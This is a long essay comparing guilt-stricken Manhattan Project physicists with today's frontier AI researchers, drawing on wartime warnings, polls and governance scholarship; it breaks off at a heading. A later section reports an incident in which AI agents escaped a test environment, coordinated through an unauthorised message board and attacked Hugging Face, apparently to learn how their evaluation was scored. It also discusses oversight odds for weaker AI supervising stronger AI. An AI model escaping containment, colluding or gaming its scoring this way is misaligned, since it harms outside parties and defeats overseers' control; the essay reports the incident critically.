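# Where the comparison between guilt-stricken atomic scientists and AI researchers breaks down

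## The comparison and the two groups it joins

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the researchers who build it with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Both groups came to fear their own work and warned the public about it. The comparison is older than the present alarm over AI, and people use it to support conflicting conclusions.

In early 1946 TIME described a lobbying office in an attic on K Street in Washington. The young scientists who ran it had almost no money, and nine in ten of them had never voted. Their chairman, the physicist William Higinbotham, was 35 and worked 70 hours a week to tell everyone in the government what an atomic war would mean. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had also worked on the Manhattan Project, came from Chicago to lobby and gave speeches around the country.

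Nearly eighty years later, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Hassabis replied by calling for an international institution to govern AI, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* (2023) had already compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Oppenheimer. Researchers also make the comparison themselves, according to Christopher Nolan, the director of the film about Oppenheimer, quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (2026).

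### The physicists

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. It grew out of a 1939 letter in which Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to act before Germany did. The project's scientists tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Estimates of the dead vary widely. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* gives a quarter of a million, which is a high estimate.

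Within weeks about a thousand of the project's scientists began to organise, most of them rank-and-file workers in their twenties and thirties, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*. Higinbotham's letters and memoirs, published by his daughter in *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* (Schletter, 2015), record that about sixty people came to a first large meeting at Los Alamos on 20 August. Ten days later some five hundred voted overwhelmingly to form an association. Its members settled on three claims: that there was no secret, since scientists anywhere could now work out how to make a bomb; that no defence could prevent great devastation; and that the world therefore needed international control. Edward Teller, later a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, refused to endorse the third claim because he considered it political, not technical. Higinbotham later heard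 that Szilard had replied that nobody should shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people where the exits are.

Scientists founded two lasting institutions that autumn. Those from several project sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945 and renamed it the Federation of American Scientists early the next year. In Chicago, Eugene Rabinowitch, John Simpson and others started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017), Rabinowitch and Simpson also wrote in Life magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn the public and its leaders. The Bulletin's Doomsday Clock first appeared on its cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight.

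Historians call the campaign of these groups, from 1945 to about 1950, the atomic scientists' movement. The Federation of American Scientists had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to its *Our History*. The movement's main aim was international control, under which nations would hand dangerous materials and facilities to a world body so that none could build bombs alone. Its more immediate aim was to keep atomic energy in the United States out of military hands. The War Department had helped to draft a bill with strict secrecy rules, and TIME reported that many scientists objected to the rules before congressional committees. The scientists, whom Newsweek called the "reluctant lobby", won civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They never won international control, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

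Accounts of these people often fail to distinguish guilt, dread and despair. Guilt is blame felt for one's own part in a harm, dread is fear of a harm to come, and despair is the belief that nothing can prevent it. Higinbotham's papers show something of each. He wrote to his mother from Los Alamos in 1945 that he was "not a bit proud of the job we have done", which is at least close to guilt. After watching the July test, he could not sleep because he kept thinking that the Soviet Union would build the same weapon and might destroy American cities. This dread came three weeks before Hiroshima. As for despair, he wrote near the end of his life that he had felt discouraged most of the time but had not given up, though a number of the scientists active at the start had. The letter is better evidence of what he felt in 1945, since he wrote the memoirs long afterwards, knowing how the arms race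 had gone. Still, both suggest that his dread led him to work and never quite turned into despair.

### The AI researchers

The companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their models already write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many people at these labs expect to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and some of them fear it. One fear is loss of control, which the physicist Max Tegmark, in TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, calls the default outcome of building machines at this level. Another is misuse, for example to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

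By late 2026 such fears had become common inside the labs. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm across the industry. In November Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. Some were asking whether to train new ones at all (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are not enough to tell what share of the staff "many" refers to.

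The harm that AI researchers fear has not happened, so most of what they voice is dread, as defined above. Some, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, have also expressed regret.

### What people use the comparison for

Some writers use the comparison to call for moral responsibility. An AI researcher writing in Scientific American worried that colleagues were too disconnected from the effects of their work, and resolved that they should not repeat the story of nuclear weapons. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an essay of 4 December, likewise draws the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists can influence what becomes of their work and so bear a heavy moral and political responsibility for it. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, adds the less flattering detail that the bomb's builders saw the danger almost from the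 start and felt powerless to impose limits.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, tried to explain why people go on building what they fear by looking for the atomic scientists' reasons in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. He found several that AI developers now give. One is that scientific discovery cannot be stopped, so the weapon will come anyway. Another is that the enemy will build it if we do not. Some people also understood the danger in theory but could not believe in it, a failing Tallarita admits he shares. His most telling case is the British physicist James Chadwick, who concluded in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable and began to take sleeping pills. Chadwick said 28 years later that he had taken them every night since. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

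From these parallels Tallarita infers that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will very probably be built. The parallels do not justify so strong a conclusion. They show that the same arguments persuade people in both fields, but a persuasive argument can be wrong. Many of the physicists feared a German bomb that did not exist, and an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cites this as a warning to AI experts who think they are in a race. According to the essay, better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project and delayed the atomic bomb.

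Governments and firms also use the history of the bomb as a policy model, some for developing AI quickly and others for containing the results. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and the US energy secretary later spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". Hassabis, as well as Altman and others at OpenAI, have looked instead to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

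### The critics

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds them partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies can likewise decide alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions. She writes that the analogy helps by drawing attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But it misleads about how the harm happens. A warhead does its damage directly, whereas a released model does harm later, through the people who misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no counterpart to the public release of a tool that anyone can use and improve.

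Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison more fully. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that its value to a state rises gradually, whereas a first bomb changes everything at once. They also argue that AI lacks an excludable input, an ingredient whose owners can keep it from others. Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium. AI's closest equivalent is the advanced computer chip, which smugglers have moved into China despite export controls.

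These critics are mostly attacking a policy model. In 2023, an AI researcher writing in Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* more directly addressed whether the builders of AI resemble the builders of the bomb as people. He observed that the physicists knew what they were making, while nobody can say exactly what AI development is aiming at. Their motives differed as well. Many on the Manhattan Project believed that they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers push for success even though they think it may hurt them.

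*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the broadest survey of the scholarship. It reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI and sorts them by problem: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation at home. These works often list differences between the two cases. The most common include the leading role of private industry in AI, in contrast to the state's early control of nuclear work, and the lack of any agreement about AI's risks like the one about nuclear risks that followed Hiroshima.

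Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful despite such differences, and sometimes because of them. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing precisely how two rivalries differ. It makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered international ownership of atomic energy. It also offers a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American plan of 1946 for international control, because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, so a scheme that locks in one country's lead in AI is likely to look unfair to its rivals too. Scholars also learn from a difference between the two technologies when they find that IAEA-style inspection would fail for software.

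She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or engaged too little with a nuclear case, so her sample leans towards authors who had found something useful in the analogy. It can show that the analogy has several functions but not how often its lessons are right. The builders' public testimony is also not one of her four problem areas. The closest work in her review is Katja Grace's study of Szilard's efforts to prevent nuclear catastrophe before the bomb existed. Grace found that those efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best.

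### When a difference matters

In an argument from analogy, we conclude that a second case will probably have a similar outcome to the first because the two share some features. A disanalogy is a difference between the cases that weakens this inference. Most differences don't weaken it, because a difference matters only if the conclusion depends on the feature that differs. The conclusion depends on a feature if the outcome in the first case would have been much less likely without it.

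AI has no equivalent of uranium. Horowitz and Kahn describe the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons as in essence an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The lack of such an input seriously weakens the argument that a similar cartel could contain AI. It does not affect the claim that frightened scientists can organise themselves in a few weeks, because the physicists did not need a monopoly of uranium to do so.

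A difference between the two groups can also strengthen a conclusion drawn from comparing them. The physicists could point to two destroyed cities and still did not obtain international control of atomic weapons. If AI researchers have no such event to point to, the physicists' failure is even more discouraging for them.

We cannot rerun history with one feature removed, a limitation that Hatz acknowledges. Any claim that the physicists' success depended on some feature of their situation therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as what they said beforehand, what the public believed and how people generally respond to warnings. Three differences stand out as candidates because each could undermine a lesson that people want to draw for AI.

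One difference is that the physicists spoke after a catastrophe, while AI researchers are warning of a harm that hasn't happened. If Congress and the public listened to the physicists because of Hiroshima, AI researchers cannot count on a similar hearing, and the physicists' example does not show that experts' dread is enough to move a country. Guilt in the full sense may also be possible only after the harm has occurred. But some of the physicists' concern predated Hiroshima. Higinbotham dated his own resolve to the test in July, and some of his colleagues had written warnings before the bomb was used, in the Franck Report and the Szilard petition.

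Another difference is that the physicists worked for the state under military secrecy, while AI researchers work for competing firms. "The Army wants to pay us to produce things, and keep quiet," the physicist Sam Allison complained to TIME in 1946, by which time most of the scientists had walked out. They had nothing to sell, and the government they lobbied owned the whole enterprise. This difference would undermine the lesson that insiders who speak out will be taken for disinterested witnesses and that their warnings will reach the one body able to act on them. Osterhout (2026) reports in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that when Coxon resigned, some people called his post a marketing ploy.

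The last concerns how many people can build the technology. Few people in the 1940s could have built a bomb, the argument runs, whereas many can build AI, and anyone can download and alter many advanced models. This affects replaceability, meaning how far someone else would do the work if one person or firm refused. If replaceability is high, the moral summons loses its practical basis, which is that scientists can stop or slow the thing they fear by withholding their labour. A researcher might still refuse in order to have no part in the harm, but that reason would hold even if the refusal changed nothing, and it does not depend on the physicists' example.

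## Warnings in the wartime documents, before the bomb was used

Some of the bomb's builders began putting their fears in writing more than a year before Hiroshima. They sent memoranda to Roosevelt and Churchill, wrote a report for the Secretary of War and signed a petition to President Truman. The claim that the atomic scientists spoke only after a catastrophe is therefore false if it means they gave no warning beforehand. But only a handful of officials could read these documents, so the warnings could do little.

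### Bohr's approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the Manhattan Project in the autumn of 1943, when he reached England after escaping from occupied Denmark. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He proposed talking to Stalin while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies and the bomb did not yet exist. If the Americans waited until they had the bomb, he argued, their offer would look like coercion.

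Oppenheimer told the story of Bohr's efforts in lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in shortened form. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and the president sent back a word of encouragement. Churchill was less receptive, and when they met he bickered with his own scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, while Bohr hardly got to speak. Bohr then wrote Roosevelt a memorandum, dated 3 July, which he later quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950). It warned that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. Bohr had a long talk with Roosevelt in late August and left greatly encouraged.

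A few weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and initialled a note that ended Bohr's hopes. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) rejects the idea of informing the world about the project and calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Oppenheimer thought the two leaders had misunderstood the proposal, because Bohr wanted a private approach to Stalin before any public announcement. Churchill was especially angry that Bohr wanted scientists to prepare the ground through their foreign contacts. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), he told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be confined.

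Bohr did not go public. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Einstein suggested he and Bohr inform leading scientists in other countries on their own, but Bohr felt bound by wartime security. Bohr wrote another memorandum in March 1945. Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt read it before dying in April.

Part of Bohr's idea survived in official advice. In June a panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer, recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it (Science Panel, 1945). The Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, agreed. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, but offered nothing. By then Stalin had been running a bomb programme for two years, based on intelligence about the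 Western one, so secrecy had hidden the matter from voters and most of Congress better than from the rival Bohr wanted to approach.

### The Franck Report

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had largely finished its main wartime task, so its scientists had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about what would come next. A committee of seven, chaired by the refugee physicist James Franck, completed its report on 11 June 1945. Franck had joined Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, and von Hippel thinks this made him alert to scientists' responsibilities.

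*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead, because scientists abroad already knew the basic facts and no country could corner the world's uranium. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, since an enemy who struck first could still destroy the main American cities. Short of dispersing those cities, the only real protection was an international agreement. That required trust, which a surprise attack on Japan would destroy. The committee therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The government could still use it against Japan later, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

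The report also argued that if agreement was hopeless, even a demonstration would be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner and reduce the American lead. It predicted that the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the bomb's first appearance, and estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the head start. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

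Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide told him falsely that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). It is uncertain whether Stimson read it, but his aide George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him on 26 June, as the National Security Archive shows. By then the four physicists on the panel had answered that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Truman never heard of the demonstration option, according to historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data.

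Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory and sat on the panel, had attached a critical note to the report. He wrote that a demonstration that failed to end the war would lead to more deaths. He also doubted that the world would accept the sacrifices needed for lasting peace unless it had first seen the bomb used in war. His belief that people would not act on a danger they had not seen is the original form of the first disanalogy, and he offered it two months before Hiroshima as a reason to drop the bomb. Bohr, by contrast, believed that the best time to act was before anyone had seen the bomb used.

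Only Compton's approach was tried. After Hiroshima, governments opened the talks on international control that Compton had hoped for, but the talks failed, as Franck's committee had feared. That does not prove Bohr right, because Stalin might have rejected an early offer too. Wellerstein leans slightly towards Compton because he suspects that, without the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, people would have had no example to cite when they argued against using later, larger bombs.

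The Chicago warning failed even though Stimson already shared the physicists' long-term fear. On 25 April, seven weeks before the warning, he had given Truman a memorandum, reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, saying that modern civilisation "might be completely destroyed" if the weapon ran unchecked. He still supported using the bomb because he considered ending the war more urgent.

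### The petition and the poll

In July 1945 Szilard tried to reach Truman with a petition. An early version, dated 3 July, opposed using the bomb on moral grounds and drew 59 signatures. He softened it to win more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), carries 70 names, including his own, all from the Chicago laboratory. Its signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They accepted that the country might "in certain circumstances" be forced to use the weapon.

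The signers also warned that a nation that set the precedent of using atomic weapons might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale", and that rival powers with uncontrolled bombs would leave every city in danger of sudden annihilation. The atomic scientists' movement later took this fear to the public.

The petition went through Compton to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, before the military stopped its circulation. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of collecting signatures. The petition had no effect on the decision to use the bomb, and Szilard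 had expected none. He wanted scientists to go on record, as Gest, one of the Oak Ridge signers, explains in the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*.

That same month Compton had the Chicago scientists polled. Farrington Daniels organised the vote, sending out the questions through section chiefs and collecting the answers in envelopes. The table gives the results from *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), with the options shortened.

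| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
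| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Supporters and critics of the bombing could both cite these figures, because most voters chose a compromise. The first three options, which all allowed military use if necessary, total 87 per cent. The second and third, which called for a demonstration first, total 72 per cent. io9's *Take the same ethics poll that Manhattan Project scientists did* reports both totals, from a blog post by Ptak (2008). *On July 4, 1945*, a post on Antiwar.com's blog, says that over 80 per cent wanted a demonstration only. Options 2, 3 and 4 do add up to that, but "only" is wrong, because just 11 per cent chose a demonstration with no military use to follow.

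The second option is also ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" might mean a blast over an empty bay or a bomb on a naval base. Compton used the same phrase in June for an attack on a city. If the 69 people who chose it meant a real target, then 61 per cent of voters favoured dropping a bomb on Japan at once, either under option 1 or as a first blow. If they meant a harmless display, the figure was only 15 per cent. Nobody can now tell how many voters read it each way.

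The poll does show that outright opposition was rare, even in the laboratory that produced the Franck Report. Only 19 of the roughly 150 people who voted chose an option that ruled out military use altogether. Most seem to have wanted to warn Japan first and were prepared to use the bomb if the warning failed. About 100 others at the laboratory did not vote, and the poll did not include Los Alamos.

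### Could a bomb ignite the air?

These documents deal with war between states. Only one wartime fear resembled the fear that AI could end the human species by accident. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb might work. Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer urgently took the question to Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. *The Decision to Risk the Future* (Kuznick, 2007) retells the visit from Compton's memoir. Compton recalled that they agreed nobody must build a bomb unless the calculations gave a firm assurance that it could not ignite the air or the sea.

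Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon concluded that ignition was not a realistic danger. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). A nuclear fire can spread only if each heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot air loses energy when radiation from its fast electrons escapes. The three physicists therefore computed a "safety factor", the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, at a range of temperatures. A value below 1 would mean the fire could spread.

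"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than it probably does, and the ratio of energy lost to energy produced still stayed above 1. Its minimum, about 1.6, occurred at temperatures far beyond the reach of any bomb then planned, where another form of energy loss would add to the margin. The paper still recommended further work because the argument was complex and little experimental data supported it. By then, the July 1945 test had taken place without igniting the air.

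Accounts differ on how small the risk had looked beforehand. In 1959 Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible and that no probability was involved. In *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord points out that bomb designers could get such calculations badly wrong. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954 they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

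Still, the physicists could settle their question in a way that AI researchers cannot yet settle theirs. They agreed on which quantities mattered and how to combine them. When they did not know a number, they could substitute a pessimistic one and check whether the conclusion still held. The test then confirmed the answer for a bomb of that size, but it would have been useless for discovering a mistake, since a mistake would have killed everyone.

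Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate a comparable figure, the probability that people lose control of a very capable AI, which he calls the "Compton constant". *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, makes a start by modelling a weaker AI trying to supervise a stronger one. Across four games, with the same gap in ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight ranged from about 9 per cent in a simulated war game to 52 per cent in a debating game. Nobody knows which game the supervision of a real superintelligence would most resemble. The physicists could assume the worst case for nitrogen and still get a reassuring answer. The oversight estimates are alarming at worst and about even at best, and people who reject the model can reasonably ignore them.

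Tests are also less decisive. A laboratory can safely test a system too weak to escape, but then it has to guess whether a stronger one would behave the same way.

### Secret warnings and public ones

Some physicists warned about the bomb before Hiroshima, but they did so in secret and to only a few officials. The slogan that physicists spoke after the harm and AI researchers before it conflates these warnings with the later public ones. Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists. He asked the government to release the report in January 1946, and the Bulletin printed a censored version that May. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that the censors had cut a sentence saying that a surprise attack might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany". The wartime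 poll of Chicago scientists appeared in print in 1948. Bohr kept his proposal out of public debate until 1950, when he wrote his open letter to the United Nations.

The public warnings came after August 1945, but they were mostly about a future war in which both sides had atomic bombs. Scientists meant such a war when they told audiences that there was no defence, and it has never happened. Like today's AI researchers, the physicists in the attic on K Street were warning of a harm that had not yet occurred.

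The wartime letters and reports offer some evidence of how governments treat private warnings, but little of whether the public will listen to experts before a disaster, because the public never had the chance. Bohr, Franck and Szilard had excellent credentials and at least some access to officials, and they changed almost nothing. AI researchers can publish their fears in a way that Bohr would not, so his failure is a poor guide to how their public warnings will be received. It is more relevant to an employee who writes a careful memorandum to a superior with a deadline.

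### What counted as proof

Before the July test, people could still doubt the bomb's power. Admiral William Leahy, one of Truman's closest military advisers, told him that the bomb would never go off and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives" (quoted in U.S. Army, 1957). After Hiroshima, the physicists' audiences might reject international control, but they did not need persuading that one bomb could destroy a city, and from that they could easily see the danger of a nuclear war.

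AI researchers also have to argue for the earlier step. In 2023 hundreds of leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of their colleagues disagree. Katja Grace, who also wrote the study of Szilard, and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one of the largest surveys of its kind. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, so the figures may not represent the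 field, but they show no consensus among those who answered.

In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Still, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried tended to know least about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it.

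For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to test whether more evidence could bring the two sides closer. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other. The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that would change the participants' minds, and one of the most promising was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The exact numbers mean little with so few participants, but the result suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about how the world works, and that a single piece of news would leave most of that disagreement in place.

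All three studies were done before AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company in 2026, and they show how divided experts were at the time.

### The "warning shot" of July 2026

That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

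The incident gives those who warn about AI stronger evidence. During a safety evaluation at a leading company, agents escaped their limits and cooperated against outsiders, which sceptics could previously call a thought experiment. An independent investigator has described how it happened, so the public has more information than it had about the bomb before August 1945.

Hiroshima showed the bomb's harm at full scale, whereas the break-in showed some of the behaviour that might lead to a much greater harm. To expect that greater harm, a person still has to believe that more capable agents will do similar things with higher stakes and that nobody will be able to stop them. Experts disagree on both points. A more ordinary explanation of the incident is that OpenAI built a poorly contained test. California's lawsuit against the company, filed in November, relies on this explanation and blames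 inadequate safeguards. Both explanations can be true, but someone can accept the second, and want better engineering and perhaps a fine, without fearing for humanity's survival.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test may be a better parallel than Hiroshima. Its fallout drifted over an inhabited atoll and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose crew came home with severe radiation sickness. One of them died. Von Hippel describes a worldwide outcry. Three years later, the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies gathered 11,000 scientists' signatures against atmospheric testing. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned all tests except those underground, though only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

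An event far smaller than the feared catastrophe can help change policy. Here the change took nine years and was limited, since both sides went on building weapons. Newspapers could also name the accident's victims, the crew of the Lucky Dragon. The break-in at Hugging Face had no comparable victims, so it is a weaker public warning, however much it worries specialists.

### Harm without a decisive event

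Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. They hope that governments will regulate AI without needing a similar disaster. But some writers doubt that AI would ever cause one. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, argues that AI is better compared to nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain chain of effects that would follow a nuclear war. Its examples of AI's harms are disinformation, polarisation and the loss of a shared sense of what is real.

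Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues take the idea much further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, take part and obey. If AI takes over these roles one by one, they argue, institutions will have less and less reason to respond to human wishes. People could lose control of their future without any single AI system rebelling. Each step might look like an ordinary gain in efficiency, and there would be no single moment when everyone saw what had happened.

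If this is right, waiting for AI's Hiroshima would be a mistake even if Compton was right that people act only on what they have seen. The usual reply to sceptics, that events will prove them wrong, would also be weaker. The forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* disagreed most about sudden catastrophe this century, which is also the kind of harm that would provide the clearest proof. They were much closer on slow harms. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would severely harm humanity over the next thousand years, whether through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery.

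Gradual harm can still be made visible, though. Fallout spread thinly over the whole world, and nobody could see or feel it. People in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, and scientists found easily measurable amounts of radioactive strontium in them. This gave parents evidence of the fallout while the tests were still going on. A slow loss of human influence would be harder to measure, because researchers would first have to agree on what to count.

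## Guilt in speeches and memoirs, and whether it can come before the harm

The wartime documents record what some of the bomb's builders feared, but little about whether they blamed themselves. The image of the guilt-stricken atomic scientist comes mainly from Oppenheimer's postwar remarks that he had blood on his hands and that the physicists had known sin. Neither remark was a plain confession, and he later rejected the role the public had given him. Some of his colleagues did feel the remorse that people attribute to him.

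### Whose blood, and whose hands

Oppenheimer went to the White House on 25 October 1945 to argue for international control of atomic weapons. Nobody recorded the conversation, and Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) compares later accounts of it. The earliest is a memo of May 1946, in which Truman complained to Dean Acheson, his under secretary of state, about a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and told him there was blood on them. That December Truman told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote in his journal that night that the scientist had said "I have blood on my hands" and that Truman had replied that the blood was on his own. Acheson repeated the story to the New York Times in 1969 and said he had been present, but Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and the Secretary of War. The handkerchief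 that Truman holds out in Nolan's film appears in neither 1946 account.

These versions all seem to go back to Truman, who told the story often, but two other accounts differ. Nuel Davis, a biographer who had interviewed Oppenheimer, quoted the remark in 1968 as "I feel we have blood on our hands". The historian Paul Boyer, relying on a conversation with a Chicago physicist, wrote that Oppenheimer had told Truman what some atomic scientists felt. So Oppenheimer may have been confessing, or he may have been describing his colleagues' feelings, which Truman took personally.

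It is also unclear whose blood he meant. According to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026), he was thinking of people who would die in a future nuclear war, not of the Japanese. If so, his most famous expression of guilt was really dread. His speeches that autumn fit this reading. At his farewell ceremony at Los Alamos, nine days before he saw Truman, he said that mankind would curse the names of Los Alamos and Hiroshima if atomic bombs joined the arsenals of a warring world. On 2 November he spoke at length to the Los Alamos scientists without naming either bombed city. But this reading is too simple, because he could have felt both dread of a future war and guilt about the Japanese. American Heritage treats his phrase for them, "poor little people", as a sign of coldness, but in Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's biography, *American Prometheus*, the secretary who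 heard him mutter it shortly before Hiroshima remembers him as troubled.

### What Oppenheimer said about sin

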